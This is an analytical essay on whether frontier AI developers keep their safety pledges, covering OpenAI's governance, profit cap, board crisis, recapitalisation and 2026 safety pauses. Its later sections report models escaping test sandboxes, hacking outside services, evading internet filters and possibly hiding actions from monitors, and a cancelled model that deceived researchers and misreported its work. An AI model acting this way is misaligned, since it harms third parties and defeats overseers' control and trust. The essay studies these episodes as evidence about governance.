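xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. Her argument is persuasive, since a person who delegates work to a model may not check every step. xAI's next test came with Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, so it must be the rate of dishonesty.

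xAI's limit was specific, and outsiders spotted the breach at once. The promise still failed, because xAI decided which models it covered and paid no obvious penalty. The limit was also a very low bar. A person who lied in 49% of difficult conversations would not have a reputation for honesty.

### Which cases become famous

The table classifies the main promises by outcome.

| Promise | What the company did | Outcome |
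|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for models that may need them | Applied them to Claude Opus 4 | Kept at a cost |
| Anthropic: sabotage reports on its best models | Published one for Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept cheaply |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 tests in advance | Dropped the promise 52 days before the launch | Amended, possibly after it fell due |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Replaced it with conditional delays | Amended before it fell due |
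| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for Superalignment | Reportedly gave far less and dissolved the team | Broken |
| OpenAI: safeguards whatever rivals do | Added the adjustment clause | Amended before it fell due |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at the High level | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | Broken, on its critics' reading |
| Google: a report with each major release | Published three weeks late | Broken, then carried out |
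| xAI: no model that lies half the time | Exempted its coding model | Broken, on a plain reading |
| xAI: the same limit for Grok 4.1 Thinking | Released it at 49% | Kept cheaply |

Anthropic eventually amended its promise to pause, the most costly on the list to keep. Google broke its promise outright, although it was among the least costly. Companies seem to treat costly promises with more care, perhaps because they can foresee the trouble of keeping them. A count of broken promises would therefore miss Anthropic's amendment, which was the most important retreat.

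The table can't show how often companies keep their promises, because these promises became famous when something went wrong or a critic thought it had. Suppose companies keep 80 of 100 promises, and journalists report 90% of the broken ones but only 10% of the kept ones. Readers would then hear about 18 broken promises and 8 kept ones, and conclude that companies break about 69% of their promises when the true figure is 20%.

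Including every unbroken promise could skew a list the other way, because many of those promises would be untested. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, for example, looks sound until a model reaches it. Outsiders also cannot count the cases in which an executive quietly dropped an internal plan, or in which engineers worked through a weekend to satisfy a rule.

Companies also choose their examples. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin listed disappointing decisions by the company, including its rewritten RSP and huge purchases of computing power. Amodei replied with good decisions that had been costly, such as strict biological filters, the delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks legitimate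 considerations compelled several of them. Anthropic also hadn't promised most of them beforehand, so they are better evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up money than that they will do so when an earlier commitment requires it.

### Promises that can change and still bind

Karnofsky (2024) published the best defence of this rewriting in December 2024, before most of it happened. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he compared early safety commitments to the first rough version of a software product. Nobody yet knew how to measure the risks well, and waiting for mature methods could take decades, so he thought companies should publish imperfect rules and improve them as they learned. Critics could then usefully ask how often companies revised their rules, and whether they listed the open questions and eventually answered them.

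He was right that some early rules would turn out badly. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule led to rushed tests, and a company that couldn't change the schedule would have kept rushing them. But if frequent revision were the standard, Anthropic would look like a model of good practice, with nine versions of its rules in under three years, even though one of them removed the promise that many people cared about most. How often a company revises its rules matters less than whether the changes loosen them and whether the changes come just before the rules would have applied.

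Anthropic told Obsolete that it can't update the policy whenever it likes, because changes must follow a defined process. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. That is better than letting one executive quickly rewrite the policy. But no one outside the company has to approve a change, and Anthropic can wait until the day it takes effect to publish the new version.

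A notice period would be the simplest improvement. If Anthropic had been required to wait 90 days before loosening a rule, it would have had to delay the launch of Claude Opus 4 or launch it under the old promise to define ASL-4 tests and the old standard of protection against insiders. Changes that tighten a rule could take effect immediately. A notice period wouldn't have preserved the pledge to pause, though, because Anthropic dropped it well over 90 days before reaching the threshold.

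Requiring outside consent is a stronger safeguard. Anthropic already requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. It could also require the trust's consent to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees would then need good technical advice, with better advice needed the more dangerous a mistake would be.

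Some illustrative arithmetic makes the point. Imagine that a rule blocks 100 releases, of which 30 would have been safe and 70 dangerous. If nobody can change the rule, the company needlessly holds back 30 safe models. If the company drops the rule whenever it costs money, it releases 70 dangerous ones. Now let an outside body decide, and suppose that it judges 80% of both kinds correctly. It frees 24 of the safe models but also lets through 14 of the dangerous ones. Let D be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and H the loss from holding back a safe one. The outside body does better than the unchangeable rule only if

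14D < 24H, or D < 1.7H

A dangerous release could easily do a hundred times as much harm as a needless delay. Even an outside body that was right 99% of the time would do better than the rigid rule only if that ratio were below about 42. An outside body therefore has to be extremely accurate or refuse whenever it has serious doubts. The comparison is a little unfair to the outside body, though, because few companies would accept a rule that nobody could change.

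A company can also state in advance when it may relax a rule, as OpenAI did. This works best if outsiders can observe the condition and the company has to prove that it has been met. OpenAI could let an independent evaluator decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own. Anthropic could reverse its burden of proof and delay a highly capable model unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was about to release one. This would still address the collective action problem, because Anthropic could proceed when pausing alone would be pointless, but it could no longer proceed just because it didn't know what its rivals were doing.

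## OpenAI's profit cap, non-profit control and staff equity

An outside body can stop a company from relaxing its rules only if it has power over that company. OpenAI has been trying to build such a body into its ownership structure for longer than any other frontier developer. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, and since 2019 the non-profit's board has had the legal power to overrule the business that makes the models.

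### The 2019 design

By early 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and researchers. It created OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees could earn a return while the non-profit's board kept control. In announcing it, OpenAI (2019) promised that the mission would come before profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and they couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if that cost them their whole stake.

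The partnership also capped what each investor could earn. For first-round investors the cap was 100 times the money they put in, and anything above it went to the non-profit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which reaches its cap at $1 billion.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
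| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a safety reason for the cap as well as a charitable one. Without a limit, shareholders might want the company to pursue unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

The same $10 million investment shows when this works. Suppose the stake is worth $900 million if OpenAI finishes its tests. Skipping them has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of wiping it out. An investor without a cap would skip the tests, because the gamble is worth $1,080 million on average. A capped investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the gamble is worth $600 million on average and he would prefer the tests. If the stake is worth only $200 million with the tests, the gamble is worth $240 million with or without the cap, so he would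 skip the tests.

A cap therefore does more for safety than a pledge to give away a fixed 80%, which would leave both of those choices unchanged. But it restrains only investors who are already close to the limit, and in 2019 they needed a hundredfold gain to reach it. The non-profit also receives every dollar above the cap, so its directors' lack of a personal stake mattered as much as the cap.

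The cap also varied between investors and could change over time. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which also quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft was not in the first round, Fortune (2019) reported, so the first-round cap of 100 times did not apply to it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would double in about four years and pass 600 times in ten. An investor whose stake grew more slowly than 20% a year would never reach the cap. OpenAI had allowed for such changes in 2019, when it wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

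In the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors got nothing.

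To keep that promise, a frontier developer would have to give up almost everything it competes for, and the promise sounds precise because it states a probability. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, it left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and no rival could force it to help.

OpenAI now says little about the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left it out. When OpenAI set out its policy agenda in June, it named those principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and a 2025 agreement with California requires the company to keep it there. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and to say how it would carry it out. The matter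 is no longer remote, because in an interview the campaign cites, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

### November 2023: the board uses its power

On 17 November 2023 four of the non-profit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Up to this point the 2019 design worked as written, and the directors didn't need the investors' consent. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

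Three days later Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

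Many of the people who signed had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Shares worth $1 million in that deal would have been worth about $340,000 at the earlier valuation, and perhaps nothing if the staff had left. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

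That is strong circumstantial evidence, but the staff had other reasons to sign. Many liked Altman and had joined because of him. The directors gave almost no explanation, so an employee who cared a lot about safety had no particular reason to think the dismissal served it. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and some employees later told reporters they had felt pressure to sign. Since more than 90% of staff signed, the signatories must have included recent recruits who had earned little equity.

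Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that the company would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined it, which reduced what employees stood to lose by leaving. The offer also made their threat to leave believable, and so made it more likely that Altman would return and the share sale would survive. To tell whether employees signed for money or out of loyalty, a researcher would need to know who signed, in what order and with what holdings, and nobody has published that. Most likely, equity and loyalty both favoured signing, so very few employees had to choose between them.

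Whatever their motives, the staff could resign, and a control arrangement that stops shareholders from replacing directors can't prevent that. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. The papers every investor had signed support her view. But the collapse would have moved OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, where no non-profit board could overrule anyone, so the directors could have destroyed the company without slowing the work. Anthropic's trust has the same weakness because it also acts through directors.

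According to Reuters, the directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but Dario Amodei declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, but the directors don't appear to have invoked the Charter clause.

The episode is an imperfect test of a safety pledge, because it may not have been about safety. A law firm that the new board hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, wrote in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They were defending their own decision, but the outcome supports their claim. If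 directors with full legal authority couldn't make a dismissal last, they would have struggled to cancel a product that the value of everyone's shares depended on.

### The exit agreements: equity as a reason for silence

Six months later, staff equity caused a different problem. OpenAI paid employees partly in profit participation units, which are claims on the partnership's profits rather than ordinary shares. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported what happened to those units when employees left.

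OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose units that had already vested. The company's documents also allowed it to exclude former employees from future share sales, which could leave them unable to turn their units into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity at stake was worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's net worth, and was prepared to lose all of it.

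His willingness to give up that money made his warnings more believable, as a sunk-cost signal would. Somebody who merely disliked his old boss would probably have taken the money. But the prospect of the same loss kept other people quiet. An employee with $1.7 million at stake would speak only if speaking was worth more than that to him, so outsiders couldn't tell whether those who stayed silent had no complaints or had complaints that mattered less to them than the money.

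OpenAI reversed course in less than a week. Altman wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. He may not have read them closely, although they gave the company control over its employees' savings. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

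OpenAI lost very little by changing the agreements, since by its own account it had never used the power it was giving up. Its managers had written the terms and withdrew them after a reporter obtained documents that the terms were designed to keep secret. The story broke in the same week as the resignations from the Superalignment team, which had reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, and recruits could read about both. The exit terms had also undermined OpenAI's other commitments, because former employees are often the only people outside a company who know whether it kept a promise about its internal work.

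### The 2025 recapitalisation

The cap became more expensive to keep as OpenAI grew. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is an example of time inconsistency, because OpenAI had offered the cap when few people wanted its shares and wanted to withdraw it once investors would pay tens of billions of dollars for uncapped returns.

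OpenAI couldn't restructure on its own because state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. Its original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain describes the planned result as an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity that had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised version.

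Under that version, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. It also kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

#### What the non-profit gained and lost

Whether the non-profit is financially better off depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let V be everything the company eventually pays out, and let K be the most that capped investors and employees could have claimed. Under the old rules the non-profit received whatever was left after K. Under the new ones it receives about 0.26V, if later share issues don't dilute it. The old rules were better for it when

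V − K > 0.26V, or V > 1.35K

OpenAI has never published K. If K were $1 trillion, a total payout of $1 trillion would have given the non-profit nothing under the old rules, and would give it $260 billion under the new ones. A payout of $10 trillion would have given it $9 trillion under the old rules, and would give it $2.6 trillion now. The recapitalisation therefore protects the non-profit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but costs it most in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap. OpenAI softened this loss by giving the non-profit a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

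OpenAI argues that the change strengthened the non-profit. Shares can pay for medical research today, whereas a claim on profits beyond a distant cap can't. OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a letter to Bonta that May, insisting that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons welcomed a deal that kept a non-profit in control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete.

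A tax filing valued the Foundation's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, although it had begun the year with about $14 million on hand. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates what it gained from the deal, because the $14 million leaves out the non-profit's old claim on profits above the caps.

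The OpenAI Foundation's spending has started slowly. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. $1 billion is about 0.5% of its holding, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion by September. The 5% minimum payout for private foundations, which doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, would be about $10 billion.

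#### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments on control. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

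This rule is strong but covers a narrow area. In 2019 the Charter took priority over investors in everything the partnership did, whereas the directors can now weigh profit in any decision that isn't about safety or security. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety" or "security". The rule might or might not cover a decision to sell a model to an army, or to drop a research project that earns nothing.

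OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, finally removing the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The word disappeared in the 2024 filing, which cut the statement from several sentences to one (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The legal effect is probably small, because the agreement with California refers to the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware still reads as including safe development. In any case, the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), so a noble purpose doesn't distinguish one developer from another.

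The non-profit's power over the company depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, which its board can give up. The board must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general has no explicit veto, but he could go to court within those 21 days, and OpenAI needs his consent to end the agreement that requires this notice. Anthropic gives nobody outside the company comparable notice when it loosens its safety framework.

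Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to do so in November 2023, which partly counters his claim. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, gave better evidence against the claim in court in May 2026. He testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

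Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than meet, but not how much the delays cost OpenAI, because the company hasn't disclosed which models they affected, for how long or why. A company that accepts a two-week delay might still resist a six-month one. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff to help them check what OpenAI tells them.

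The larger weakness is that most of the people supervising the company also run it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, and it is, though OpenAI could have chosen someone more convenient than a well-known safety researcher. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

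The agreements give the non-profit the final say on safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the committee's role.

The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose roughly $17 billion on its 2025 holding, about 400 times what it gave away that year. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore that loss. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also agreed as part of the deal to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so a long delay in selling its models would be harder to afford.

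### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026. A nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The deadlines had passed between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he would appeal.

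The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, which is a fair point about Musk, who founded the rival company xAI in 2023, but doesn't answer the charge. The deadline for suing should worry other donors, because OpenAI moved away from its original form gradually, from the 2019 partnership to Microsoft's growing investment and then the removal of the caps. A donor who sued at the first step would have had little damage to show, and one who waited until the damage was obvious could have missed the deadline. The attorneys general are therefore the most plausible enforcers, but they had already agreed not to object.

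### The flotation that OpenAI has postponed

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an IPO but had not decided when to hold it (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By September he had moved the IPO window to 2027 and called this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Executives have cited both safety concerns and the economy as reasons for the delay. The delay is poor evidence of restraint, because a company that wanted a higher price would also have waited.

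The approaching listing is already changing what managers ask of their staff. In an early December memo, Brockman told employees that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Those pressures are unlikely to ease before the listing, because revenue had been roughly flat since the end of September, about 20% below the company's internal goal.

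Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the IPO. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, so public shareholders couldn't take them away by themselves. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the board of the company that is preparing to list.

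## Pauses, delays and refusals in 2026

In his May testimony, Zico Kolter left out nearly all the details of the delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed much more about the work they stopped later in 2026, after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. These pauses show that both companies will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They are evidence that the companies' pledges are credible only where a company paused because of an earlier promise.

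### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment during a test of their hacking skills. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had also compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

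In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped the most advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this access piece by piece. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller experiments continued, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

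No specific pledge required the pause. If safeguards don't work as expected, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it had acted on its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Altman said that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A promise that general is easy to keep, because a two-day pause would have satisfied it as well as a two-month one.

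OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The only figure it published is an estimate that the automated systems now monitoring its advanced models during training and testing add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. With a fixed supply of computing power, OpenAI could then do about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about 61 days, more than four times the length of the pause.

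The comparison is rough, since the 20% varies a lot between workloads and doesn't apply to everything OpenAI does. But it suggests that the monitoring, which received much less attention than the pause, may be the larger sacrifice. The monitoring is also the kind of cost that CSET described as paid in instalments, so it is evidence of OpenAI's intentions only while the company keeps paying. OpenAI could reduce the monitoring without outsiders noticing.

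### Astra at the Critical level

While OpenAI was still repairing its systems, a different model put the Preparedness Framework to its hardest test so far. The framework's top level for hacking ability is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

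On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this only the night before. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

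In the framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also promised that such a model would have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

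OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as something the framework required, which is correct but incomplete. OpenAI can argue that it kept its word, because the duty to halt begins only when a model is Critical and it had the safeguards ready by the time it judged Astra to be Critical.

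The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI also decided when to reach the verdict. A company could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category until its safeguards were finished, and the duty to halt would never apply. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this deliberately. It went public within a day of its first warning, though it could have waited until the tests were complete. But OpenAI's rule would be much stronger if doubt alone triggered the halt. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them.

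It is also debatable whether OpenAI specified a standard for Critical models. *Path to Astra* describes the measures that protect Astra, including tighter isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning and restricted access to its strongest hacking abilities. It doesn't give a general standard that an outsider could use to judge whether those measures were enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, had noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

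The expected update had not arrived either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. *Path to Astra* announced no new version. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because the update was only expected, but it judged its first Critical model under rules it had described as unfinished for that purpose.

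OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards work comes mainly from its own tests. In one set, testers used tricks called jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore relies on other safeguards too, such as closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

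In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face attack, so the result is good evidence that the company addressed that failure but weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible for most problems, but it discourages a complete halt.

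The original version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only if a model's risk was "high" or lower with safeguards in place, and release only if it was "medium" or lower. OpenAI might have argued that safeguards brought Astra's risk down to medium, but it would have had to put the model in a named category. The current rule requires only that OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

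Some of the burden of this caution fell on customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When a business uses the model through its own software, a flagged task stops. The delay was short, with 27 days between the first warning and the release.

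In November OpenAI released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both that rating for hacking. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra to use. If OpenAI's safeguards are as good as it believes, the framework is working as intended, since its purpose was to make powerful models safe to release. But OpenAI once associated the Critical level with halting development, and it now gives that rating to its everyday assistant. The public still depends largely on OpenAI's word that the safeguards have kept pace with the models' abilities.

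### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI's new defences failed on 20 September. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to question an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The model did little harm. It didn't identify the person and asked for more information.

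OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown did not happen, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had written that when an alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff would be expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert suggested such a breach, OpenAI missed its target by a wide margin about a month after announcing it.

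The company then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It made repairs, cut its training systems off from the internet and resumed on 1 October.

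OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

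During the same 11 days, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

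Of these episodes, this one comes closest to what safety pledges are supposed to produce, which is a developer withholding a valuable model because of its test results. It is less clear that a pledge caused the decision. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a company with no safety framework might have held it back to avoid angering customers. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cited the decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards, and both motives could have contributed.

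The loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 was also limited, because OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on which day in October GPT-6.1 had been planned for, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat that autumn, and the missing release may have contributed, though nobody has shown that it did.

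### Anthropic's halted tests and riskier training

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in three incidents during tests. A testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed it internet access.

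Anthropic responded by stopping outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopping its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the tests had resumed under stricter rules. Testers must now isolate the model, tell it plainly what it may not touch and watch it as it works. Most of the paused training had also resumed, but some environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

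The halt to outside testing is an odd example of restraint because, although it protected third parties from further break-ins, it also meant that fewer outsiders were examining Anthropic's models. It would have cost the company a lot only if it had delayed a release until the tests were finished, and Anthropic hasn't reported such a delay. The pause in training was a more direct sacrifice, though Anthropic gave no figures for the cost of either measure.

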